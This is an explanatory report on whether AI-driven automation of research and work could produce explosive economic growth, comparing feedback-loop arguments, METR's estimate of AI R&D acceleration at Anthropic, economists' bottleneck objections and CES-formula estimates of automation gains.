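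A simplified case shows why the sum matters. Suppose that AI does all the research on software and chips, and that the number of chips is fixed. Doubling research effort eventually makes software 1.5 times as efficient and chips 1.4 times as fast. Either improvement alone would less than double the amount of research AI can do, so progress would slow down. With both, the same number of chips could do 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1 times as much research, so progress could keep accelerating. The effect would be stronger if the extra output also paid for more chips.

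Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, drew on Halperin and Houlden's mathematical work to estimate the odds that each of three such loops would sustain acceleration on its own, assuming that AI research has been automated. Its estimates are about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology, and 80% for chip production. Chip production has the highest estimate because, as in the replication argument, a second chip factory needs no new ideas. But factories take years to build, so this loop is probably also the slowest.

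In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrate to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, automating 5% of the economy's tasks directly raises output by at most 11%. The spurt view relies on this direct gain, but in the simulation nearly all the growth must come from feedback between sectors.

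Any path to a singularity in six years would concentrate its growth near the end, so ordinary growth today is weak evidence against one. On the simplest hyperbolic path, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time remaining. An economy that grew by 3% a year with six years to go would reach 9% with two years left, 18% with one year left and 36% with six months left. The simulated path need not have this shape. In either case, physical limits would cut off the most dramatic part.

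Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks, the obvious objection, do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. The formula for partial automation gives a rough idea of how fast that might be. With an elasticity of 0.5 and machines so plentiful that only the remaining tasks limit output, growth of 30% a year requires AI to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks every year, and growth of 100% requires 29%. For growth to keep accelerating, that percentage has to keep rising.

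Growth would keep accelerating only if automation kept spreading to more tasks. If it stalled at some share of them, the explosive growth would turn out to be a short spurt. Continued automation is a demanding condition, but not an absurd one if AI is improving itself and each generation can do jobs the last could not. It leaves little room for tasks that people keep for legal or social reasons.

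### How many researchers can work at once

The software loop gets the most attention because it could run on existing chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If that relationship held after AI took over the research, doubling the effort would more than double the efficiency of the software, and the same chips could run more than twice as many AI researchers. Forethought concludes that AI able to automate its own development could create far more advanced systems within months.

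That comparison comes from a period in which research teams grew slowly. After automation, the number of researchers could quickly rise a thousandfold, and Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, doubts that research could make use of so many at once. No number of engineers can double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over. Standard growth models include diminishing returns to research effort but not this limit, so in them enough effort can still make technology advance at any speed.

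AI research has the same problem in two forms. Some computations have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work, which gets harder as their number grows. Trammell calls tools that ease these constraints, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, "parallelization technology".

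The outcome depends on how quickly those tools improve. If they improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual prediction of an explosion holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion happens later. If they improve just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once, without further acceleration.

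Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. Automated researchers could share code and experiment logs without years of training, and they could become more intelligent as well as more numerous. Nobody has properly measured the point at which extra agents stop helping. Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time.

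### AI research at Anthropic in 2026

The most detailed evidence so far on the software loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

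The public part of the case rests on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the lower number may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

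*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for judging whether acceleration would continue.

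Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software, so if training runs grow at the old rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and computing power matter equally, doubling the pace of software research takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times the labor. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

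Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to agree, but people judge their own speed badly. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Kwa (2026), also at METR, used a different method and got a lower estimate. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers had spent half their time on coding, and AI helped with nothing else, their total output would have risen to about 2.8 times its earlier level. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI probably speeds up the least important code the most. Even a 2.8-fold gain for researchers would make research as a whole only about 1.8 times as fast, because research is also limited by computing power.

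Kwa's estimate is several months older than Cotra's and counts only help with code, which could explain part of the gap between 2.5 and 10. The rest of the gap shows how much these figures depend on assumptions about labor and computing power. Both estimates suggest a real acceleration, but they don't show that it sustains itself, because human staff and computing power were growing too. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, enough to multiply effective research input by about 1.6 annually without any help from AI.

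Davidson and colleagues assume fully automated software research in their simulation, but it does not yet exist. Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects a fully automated research system by 2028, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of that year. Both have a commercial interest in such forecasts.

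### From faster AI research to faster growth

Faster progress on benchmarks does not directly raise economic output. METR's estimate mostly covers tasks with clear answers, while much paid work has no clear answer. A better model also adds nothing to gross world product until someone uses it to produce more, and an AI company that devotes its chips to research has fewer left to serve customers.

Faster research could still make a spurt steeper. Suppose AI would have needed ten years to automate enough work to quadruple output, for growth of 14.9% a year. If AI improves twice as fast throughout, and firms' adoption keeps pace, output still quadruples but does so in five years, growing 32% a year. If firms need ten years to reorganize anyway, faster research changes very little.

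A one-time boost to research would not keep growth accelerating either, even if it reached every field. Suppose AI raised research effort across the whole economy to ten times its previous path and held it there. Productivity growth would jump at first, then fall back to its old rate as ideas became harder to find. With λ/φ at 0.32, productivity would eventually be about 2.1 times what it would otherwise have been, which growth theory calls a level effect.

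For this to become lasting acceleration, research effort has to keep rising in step with the output it creates. The software loop might sustain that rise for a while on existing chips. After that, someone has to pay for more chips, power stations and laboratories. Davidson and colleagues' economic loop can supply the money only if AI is raising output outside the AI industry.

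## The view that bottlenecks would spread the gains over decades

Many economists accept that AI may eventually do most work and still expect the bottlenecks to ease too slowly for a spurt.

### A century of automation at 2% growth

Clancy's main evidence is the record of earlier automation. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and the clerks who once did calculations by hand. Firms could build as many of these machines as they wanted, and the displaced workers moved to other jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for partial automation relies on these same two sources of gain, yet US growth stayed near 2%. Growth didn't pick up even though rising wages over the century gave firms more reason to automate the remaining work and rising research budgets gave them more money to do it.

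Automating research made no visible difference to growth either. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that many of the great inventions since 1870 also automated part of the work of finding new ideas, for instance through better scientific equipment. Jones suggests that electricity, engines and semiconductors may be what kept growth from slowing down, and that AI may only do the same for a while longer. Clancy similarly explains the steady growth with a model by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose that inventing enough new technology for 2% growth takes many tasks, all of them essential, and that each task needs 1% more hours every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the researchers they free provide just enough extra hours for the remaining tasks,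 and growth stays at 2%.

Even a famous technology can add little in any one year. The steam engine contributed 0.2% a year to productivity growth for 20 years in the mid-nineteenth century and 0.38% a year for the next 20, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*

### Besiroglu's reply and Clancy's answer

Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth most likely requires automation to speed up or become complete, and gave two reasons to expect this from AI. First, each past machine automated a small part of production, and firms had to make expensive changes around it to benefit from it. AI that could do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once with fewer such changes. Second, past automation depended on engineers, whose number grows slowly, while companies can improve AI partly by adding computing power, which grows in proportion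 to investment. Besiroglu said the computation used to train AI systems had doubled every six months over the previous decade. (That is roughly a millionfold rise, although both debaters later called it 100-million-fold.) Besiroglu expected the world to have enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks within a few decades of having enough for the first 20%.

Clancy answered that all this computing power had not yet made the economy grow faster. In 2023 that was weak evidence, since the systems trained with it had barely begun to do paid work. Clancy argued mainly that "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow each further step. Most jobs involve physical work. Many leave no written record for a machine to learn from, so an AI system might have to learn them as slowly as a human apprentice does. Crops take a season to grow, and a disease progresses at its own pace during a drug trial.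 Audiences still pay to see live performers. Car makers in the United States usually have to sell through dealers, builders need planning permission, and plumbers and cosmetologists need licenses. In politics and advertising, rivals could use AI mainly to cancel out each other's efforts.

Besiroglu replied that a company that now launches one rocket, watches it explode and redesigns it could launch dozens of different designs at once. He also argued that regulators would struggle to keep AI out, because the cost of training a given system was falling by about 60% a year and the profits from using it would be enormous. A scarce material, in his view, could hold back growth only if the economy could not do without it, nobody could find a substitute, and even a huge effort could not raise the supply about tenfold.

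Clancy conceded that no single obstacle would prevent explosive growth, but argued that the obstacles add up. Materials would be the obstacle in one industry, time in another and regulation in a third. Clancy also found Besiroglu's replies speculative, and the political ones partly circular, because AI would already have to be very powerful before its owners could force governments to remove the obstacles to making it powerful.

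The accumulation argument doesn't by itself support a delay of decades, because different firms and governments can work on a billion bottlenecks at once. The delay depends on the slowest important bottlenecks, not on how many there are. If four-fifths of tasks met only minor obstacles, output could still rise up to 25-fold at an elasticity of 0.5. Clancy's argument therefore holds only if a large share of the economy is slow, and the debate includes examples but no measurement of that share.

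### Measuring past automation with ChatGPT

Jones and Tonetti provide measurements for the past. They apply the task-based model, in which each task has one productivity for machines and another for people, to US data on output, wages and capital. The data for the private business sector cover 1950 to 2023, and farming and four other industries have separate series.

Official statistics don't record what share of tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead, a step they call "heroic". For the car industry, they first asked it for 100 essential tasks that people could do in principle and that carmakers performed both in 1950 and today, such as assembling engines or fitting windshields. They then had it estimate what fraction of each task machines did every ten years from 1957 to 2017, and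 averaged the estimates.

In private business, machines did about 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. The rate ranged from 1.6% in retail to 4.2% in the computer industry.

These numbers help answer Clancy's objection. The share of tasks left to people fell from about two-thirds to one-fifth. With plentiful machines and the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, the formula for partial automation gives a roughly sixfold gain. Spread over 73 years, that is 2.5% a year, close to the 2.3% they measure for labor productivity after adjusting for labor's share of income. So past automation may well have brought a gain as large as the formula predicts, but too slowly for anyone to notice a spurt. The same change within ten years would have meant growth of nearly 20% a year.

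Jones and Tonetti choose a lower elasticity than Erdil and Besiroglu do. The usual estimates of how easily capital replaces labor include firms switching tasks from people to machines, so they overstate how easily one task makes up for another. At an elasticity of 0.3, automating 90% of tasks raises output at most 27-fold, compared with 100-fold at 0.5. Income data also support a low elasticity. Computers' share of US business income peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and is about 3.0% now, although there is vastly more computing power. If computing could easily stand in for other tasks, its share should have risen as it became cheap.

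### Why the switch itself gains nothing

Jones and Tonetti ask how much of past growth came from automation, and one of their answers is zero. Suppose a task costs a firm $100 when a person does it, and the cost of using a machine falls by 5% a year. The firm switches when the machine also costs $100, so the switch itself saves nothing. Ten years later, the machine costs about $60 and a person might still cost about $100, but that saving comes from improvements in the machine after the switch.

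This leads to a short formula for the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined:

TFP growth = people's improvement and other sources + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

For private business since 1950, the numbers are −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs, and people hardly improved by this measure. Jones and Tonetti find this less odd than it looks, because the data already adjust for education, and a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950.

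In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation accounts for nearly all of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP). If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, or 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points a year. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, instead of reaching 42%, and further improvements in the machines would have made almost no difference. The losses are smaller for industries in which automation stops in 1987, ranging from 20% in computers to 57% in motor vehicles.

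The figure of 87% depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the smallest gap consistent with the data drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the calculation no longer shows that automation mattered. The loss also varies with the elasticity, from 57% at 0.1 to 134% at 0.5, and a loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti say they still need to repeat the ChatGPT exercise many times to check its consistency. Between the January and March 2026 drafts, the gap they report across all sectors dropped from at least 5 points to at least 3.

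### Two simulated futures

To simulate future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a loop like Davidson's to the model. A fixed share of output pays for new ideas, which improve machines much faster than they improve people and so automate more tasks in both production and research. The simulations therefore allow for acceleration, and they estimate how long it takes to get through the bottlenecks.

In a simulation where AI continues the past pattern of private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth. For decades, statisticians could not distinguish this path from ordinary variation. Whether machines eventually take over every task or permanently leave some to people makes almost no difference to the simulated results for the next 75 years.

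In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The dates are misleading because the starting growth rate is about twice the actual rate. It is more useful to know that growth takes about ten years to rise from 4% to 6% and another ten to approach 10%. An economy that followed the same path from 2026 would reach each stage six years later.

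The simulations differ so much because of how strongly growth feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti summarize this in a number, Φ (phi), which has the same role as the sum λ/φ + β in Erdil and Besiroglu's condition. Above 1, growth explodes. They show that it is approximately

Φ ≈ [ people's improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ) ] / initial growth of total output

For private business, Φ is (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7) / 3%, or about 1, and the exact value in the simulation is 0.95. For the computer case, it is about 2. Private business is therefore very close to the threshold, and an automation rate of 2% instead of 1.7% would push it over. But crossing the threshold would barely change the next few decades. Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate the number of years until growth explodes as 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth per person). With an automation rate of 2%, Φ is 1.12 and the explosion is more than 400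 years away. In the computer case, the formula gives 23 years, but in the full simulation growth explodes after about 40.

Their first simulation therefore supports the claim that no spurt would be seen, while in the second, growth keeps accelerating, but more slowly than Davidson expects. Jones and Tonetti regard the two as extremes and expect something in between. In a February talk, summarized by Balsinde (2026) in *Past Automation and Future AI*, they put the delay before explosive growth at 75 years. By May, Jones was showing a version of the faster case in which growth reaches 13%, which Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates to 2040. Jones also co-authored *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), where growth in the most extreme of three scenarios rises to 15% a year by 2030.

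### Whether history covers a technology like AI

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and argues that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, stop too early to capture a recent change in AI. About a decade ago, AI systems began to carry what they learn from one task to another, and the data end before this could affect output. Bayesian Investor also expects robots as capable as a typical person to arrive around 2030. The elasticity would then stop mattering, because human labor would no longer be the bottleneck.

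Economists call electricity and computers general-purpose technologies. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) say such a technology must spread widely, lead to related inventions and keep improving. AI appears to meet all three criteria. But while an electric motor could drive many kinds of machine, someone had to design a separate machine for each task. A system that can learn any task would be general in a stronger sense than any technology in the data since 1950. The data are therefore good evidence of how long firms take to reorganize around a new technology, but much weaker evidence of how many tasks one system could take over at once.

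Neither simulation tests whether a general learner could make many tasks cheap to automate within a few years of each other. The computer case makes machines improve faster but keeps the same ranking of tasks from easy to hard, which Jones and Tonetti fitted to data from 1950 to 2023. That ranking has a long tail of tasks at which machines are very poor, and a general learner might shorten it.

The critics' case requires automation to move much faster than it has in the past. At an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks every year, which is ten times the average rate since 1950 and four times the rate in the computer industry. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. But software development doesn't have to wait for new vehicles or roads, and Jones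 and Tonetti's own estimates show automation there speeding up substantially.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* identifies assumptions that may make the simulations too slow. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, although companies would have good reason to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model has no digital workers whose number can grow with investment. It also assumes that either a machine or a person does each task, while many people now use AI as an assistant. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their tasks by 0.5% a year, a number they chose "via introspection". If AI assistants raised that rate to 3%, annual growth would rise by about 2.5 percentage points even if automation went no faster.

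A sudden fall in the cost of AI would also break the assumption that firms switch at equal cost. If AI went overnight from costing more than a person to costing a tenth as much, firms would save 90% as soon as they switched. Similarly, a firm that waits five years to adopt a cheaper machine gets five years of savings at once. But the assumption mostly affects how the gain is classified. If the cost of AI fell smoothly by 90% within a year and firms switched on the day it matched a wage, the switch itself would still save nothing, and the whole saving would come over the following months and be counted as "better machines". Either way, the gain depends on how far the cost falls below the wage and how many tasks this affects. At an elasticity of 0.3, doing half of the economy's tasks at a tenth of the cost would roughly double output, if everyone displaced found other work. That would be a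 growth spurt if it happened over five years, but would add 1.5% a year if it were spread over fifty.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low forecast, by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, includes a saving at the moment of switching. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1% a year. The method multiplies four numbers. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists them alongside those Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used in a 2024 reply.

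| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The first two numbers in Acemoglu's column imply that AI would profitably take over 4.6% of tasks within the decade. Aghion and Bunel accept his formula but dispute his inputs. Each of their inputs is at most about three times Acemoglu's, but the product is ten times as large. Their result, 6.8% over ten years, is still only about 0.7% a year, which would be welcome but far from a growth spurt.

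The size of the cost saving limits Acemoglu's estimate more than the share of tasks does. If AI could profitably do every task but saved only 27%, his formula would give a gain of about 14%. A saving of that size fits an assistant that makes a worker somewhat more productive. A system that replaced the worker at a small fraction of the wage would save far more, and the formula would no longer be reliable because it is an approximation for small changes. The estimate is therefore best read as a forecast about the AI of 2024 and modest extensions of it.

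In the Fortune article *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024), Acemoglu wrote that AI might progress so fast that it could suddenly do much more than 4.6% of tasks, or might transform science. He thought neither likely, because very few US companies were using AI and he expected adoption to be slow.

AI has improved enormously since then, but Acemoglu's estimate has hardly changed. Digital Today reported in May 2026 that his view had not changed much in two years. A month later, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put the estimate at roughly 0.55% over the next decade, slightly lower than the original. In October, in a debate collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu called AI "potentially very important and transformative". That description is compatible with his estimate only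 if most of the transformation doesn't show up in measured productivity or happens after the next ten years.

### Slow growth despite rapid progress in AI

The case for slow gains no longer depends on doubting what AI can do. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but they still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. Over 15 years, growth of 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich, while 16.6% would make them ten times as rich. Moll and Imas suspect that few people who predict growth rates like 16.6% would predict a tenfold rise in income if asked directly.

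On this view, double-digit growth would require five conditions. Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce. There must be buyers for the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. Technology must advance explosively because AI automates research.

A temporary spurt could happen without the last of the five conditions, although Moll and Imas say that all five must hold. They themselves write that a textbook growth model can produce a short explosion once capital replaces labor, and Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument reaches 30% growth with no new ideas. The first two conditions are harder to do without, since fast automation in only a few industries would leave the rest of the economy as the bottleneck. Moll and Imas have bet that US growth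 per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, a bet they would win even if it ran at 12% for several years.

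## How large the one-off gain would be

Economists and AI researchers using the same formula to combine tasks have estimated gains from partial automation ranging from 2% to a hundredfold. The estimate depends on the share of the economy's work that AI takes over, how easily other tasks can substitute for those left to people, whether displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and how plentiful AI labor becomes.

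### Free software and free cognitive work

Jones and Tonetti consider an extreme case in which some fixed set of tasks becomes free, in unlimited amounts, and nothing else in the economy changes. If the other tasks account for a share f of all costs before AI, output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(σ/(1−σ))

The formula uses shares of cost, which economists can look up, because nobody can observe what fraction of all tasks AI has made free.

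Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If it became free and unlimited, GDP would rise by 0.7% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, by 0.9% at 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's preferred value), by 2% at 0.5 and by 6% at 0.75. When software's share of GDP, s, is small, the gain is roughly s × σ/(1−σ), where σ is the elasticity. In a talk in May 2026, Jones said as a general rule that the gain equals the share, so infinite software would make Americans "just 2% richer", but this holds only when the elasticity is 0.5.

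Jones and Tonetti then suppose that all cognitive work becomes free, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. Labor earns about two-thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one-third. At an elasticity of 0.3, they report a gain of 18% (the exact figure is 19%). The gain is 50% at 0.5, and at 0.75 output rises to 3.4 times its old level. A hospital with unlimited free diagnosis, scheduling and paperwork still has the same number of nurses and beds, which at a low elasticity limit how many patients it can treat.

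The software example covers only tasks that software already does. AI that writes software cheaply would also help machines take over tasks that people do now, which would raise s in the formula. The history of computing suggests that this second effect is the important one. With a fixed set of tasks, a tenfold rise in computing relative to total output would cut computers' share of income by 99.5% if the elasticity were 0.3, and by 90% if it were 0.5. Computing power has risen far more than tenfold since 2000, yet computers' share of US business income has fallen by less than a third. Either the elasticity is much closer to 1 than Jones and Tonetti believe, or computers kept taking over new tasks. Their model supports the second explanation, and if it is right, the 2% figure is a poor guide to the total effect of cheap software.

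### Whether displaced workers move

Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold example comes from the same CES formula. They write the gain as f^((1−ρ)/ρ), which in terms of the elasticity is (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). Neither paper compares its result with the other's, but the comparison takes one line of algebra:

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ)) ÷ (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)) = 1/f

The two exponents differ by 1 at any elasticity, so the two gains always differ by a factor of 1/f. This factor is the effect of full reallocation. Jones and Tonetti's example assumes that programmers and accountants add nothing more to output once their work becomes free, while Erdil and Besiroglu assume that all the freed workers and equipment are fully used in the remaining tasks.

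The table applies both formulas to the case where cognitive work is free, with s set to one-third. Its growth rates spread the gain evenly over the period and exclude ordinary growth.

| Elasticity (σ) | Reallocation | Output relative to before | Annual growth over 5 years | Annual growth over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | 1.19 times | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | Full | 1.78 times | 12.3% | 6.0% |
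| 0.5 | None | 1.50 times | 8.4% | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | Full | 2.25 times | 17.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | None | 3.38 times | 27.5% | 12.9% |
| 0.75 | Full | 5.06 times | 38.3% | 17.6% |

Only the last row reaches 30% a year, and only if the whole gain arrives within five years. But growth in several other rows would still be remarkable. At an elasticity of 0.3, for example, reallocation turns a gain that statisticians might overlook into five years of growth at 12%.

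The gap between the two formulas widens as AI takes over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti also consider the case where people keep 5% of tasks forever. They put the gain from automating the rest at 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 3.6 times when the elasticity σ is 0.3. If everyone displaced moved into the remaining 5%, the gain would be 72 times.

Jones and Tonetti accept that reallocation raises output. Their analysis of past growth contains the same exponent, 1/(1−σ), because concentrating a given number of workers on fewer tasks puts more labor into each one. They leave this effect out of their examples with free software and free cognitive work, where they assume "no other changes". The 18% is therefore best read as the gain before anyone has found a new job. How much of the remaining gain could arrive within five or ten years depends on how quickly people and equipment can move to other tasks.

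Full reallocation is too optimistic for cognitive work even in the long run, unless investment also rises. Cognitive work, physical labor and capital each account for a third of costs. If cognitive work became free and every office worker took up physical work, doing it as well as the people already there, the economy would have twice as much physical labor but no more buildings, vehicles or machines. Output would then be 1.5 times its old level at an elasticity of 0.3 and 2 times at 0.5. Those gains fall between the two formulas' estimates, and reaching the full-reallocation estimate would require new equipment.

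These differences explain the whole gap between a hundredfold gain and one of 19%. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, AI takes over 90% of tasks, the elasticity is 0.5 and there is full reallocation, which gives a gain of 100 times. Without reallocation, the gain falls to 10 times. Lowering the elasticity to 0.3 then reduces it to 2.7 times, and lowering the share of tasks automated to one-third reduces it to 1.19 times, or 19%. The size of each step depends on the order, but the share automated has the largest effect on its own. Changing only that share in the original example, from 90% to one-third, would cut the gain from 100 times to 2.25 times.

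### How much automation a spurt would take

The formulas can also be used to calculate the share of work that AI would have to take over to produce a given growth rate. Five years of growth at 30% a year multiply output by 3.7, and a milder spurt of ten years at 10% multiplies it by 2.6. The table shows the share AI would have to automate to produce each of these gains, if it did its tasks in unlimited amounts and growth had no other source.

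| Elasticity (σ) | 30% for 5 years, full reallocation | 30% for 5 years, no reallocation | 10% for 10 years, full reallocation | 10% for 10 years, no reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 95% | 49% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 73% | 38% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 28% | 35% | 21% | 27% |

Ordinary growth would lower these figures slightly. For 30% annual growth over five years with an elasticity of 0.5, getting 3% a year from other sources reduces the share needed from 48% to 44% with full reallocation, and from 73% to 69% without it.

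If cognitive work is a third of the economy, automating all of it would not produce either spurt at an elasticity of 0.5 or below, although the milder one comes close at 0.5 with full reallocation. AI would also have to take over a good deal of physical work, which requires robots. At 0.75, automating cognitive work alone could produce the milder spurt, and could produce five years of 30% growth if most of the displaced workers found equally productive work. Expecting a spurt from software alone therefore means assuming a fairly high elasticity.

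### What economists know about the elasticity

Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between tasks for the whole economy. Economists have instead estimated the elasticity between capital and labor, which describes how far firms shift from workers to machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. Erdil and Besiroglu use the range of 0.45 to 0.87 from Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke. Jones and Tonetti cite three other sources. Gechert and colleagues argue for a mean of 0.3 in a meta-analysis, Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7, and Young finds about 0.4 to 0.5.

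If these numbers did apply to tasks, they would imply the following gains from free cognitive work.

| Source of the estimate | Elasticity | Output without reallocation | Output with full reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Young | 0.4–0.5 | 1.3–1.5 times | 2.0–2.3 times |
| Oberfield and Raval | 0.5–0.7 | 1.5–2.6 times | 2.3–3.9 times |
| Knoblach and colleagues | 0.45–0.87 | 1.4–15 times | 2.1–23 times |

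Most of the disagreement is at the top of the range, because the exponent grows quickly as the elasticity nears 1. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 adds about 30 percentage points to the gain without reallocation, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.87 multiplies output almost sixfold.

When wages rise, a carmaker can add automatic inspections to reduce manual repairs, or it can buy a robot to do a task that people did before. The published estimates include both responses, but σ in the task-based model covers only the first, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper bounds on σ.

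This argument is a strong reason not to use 0.87 for tasks. It may also mean that 0.3 is too high, since the mean from Gechert and colleagues is also an estimate for capital and labor. Bayesian Investor wrote in July 2026, after hearing Jones speak, that the elasticity in Jones's model is 0.2. At that value, free cognitive work raises output by 11% without reallocation and by 66% with it.

Even a good estimate from past data might not hold for AI. The CES formula keeps the elasticity constant however cheap a task becomes, but most of the evidence comes from changes in wages and machine prices much smaller than those AI might bring. *AI and Scale*, by Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), models what determines the elasticity between labor and AI. In the model, a firm pays a fixed cost to train or adapt an AI system for each task. A firm that does more of the task can spread this cost over more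 work, so AI's advantage over people depends on scale as well as wages. The elasticity between labor and AI, like the one between capital and labor, includes the effect of tasks moving between them. It could therefore rise as AI becomes easier to adapt, even if σ stayed the same.

### Jones's figure of 19%

GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labor, and with it 50% of the economy's inputs, according to one of the illustrative calculations in Jones's essay on AI and growth, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. The journal's managing editor reports the calculation on the blog Conversable Economist.

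Two sets of assumptions produce this number. The formula without reallocation gives 18.9% if half of all costs are automated and the elasticity is 0.2, and 19.0% if a third are automated and the elasticity is 0.3. The first pair fits the blog's description and the elasticity that Bayesian Investor reports. The second is the example in Jones and Tonetti's paper, where cognitive work is half of labor income but only a third of GDP. A reader could easily mistake "half of labor" for "half of inputs". The first pair seems more likely, but both results round to 19%, so the number doesn't show which pair was used.

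The choice of assumptions matters once people change jobs. With full reallocation, output would rise to 2.4 times its old level under the first pair of assumptions and 1.8 times under the second. Both gains are well above 19%, so 19% is not an upper limit on what free cognitive work could add.

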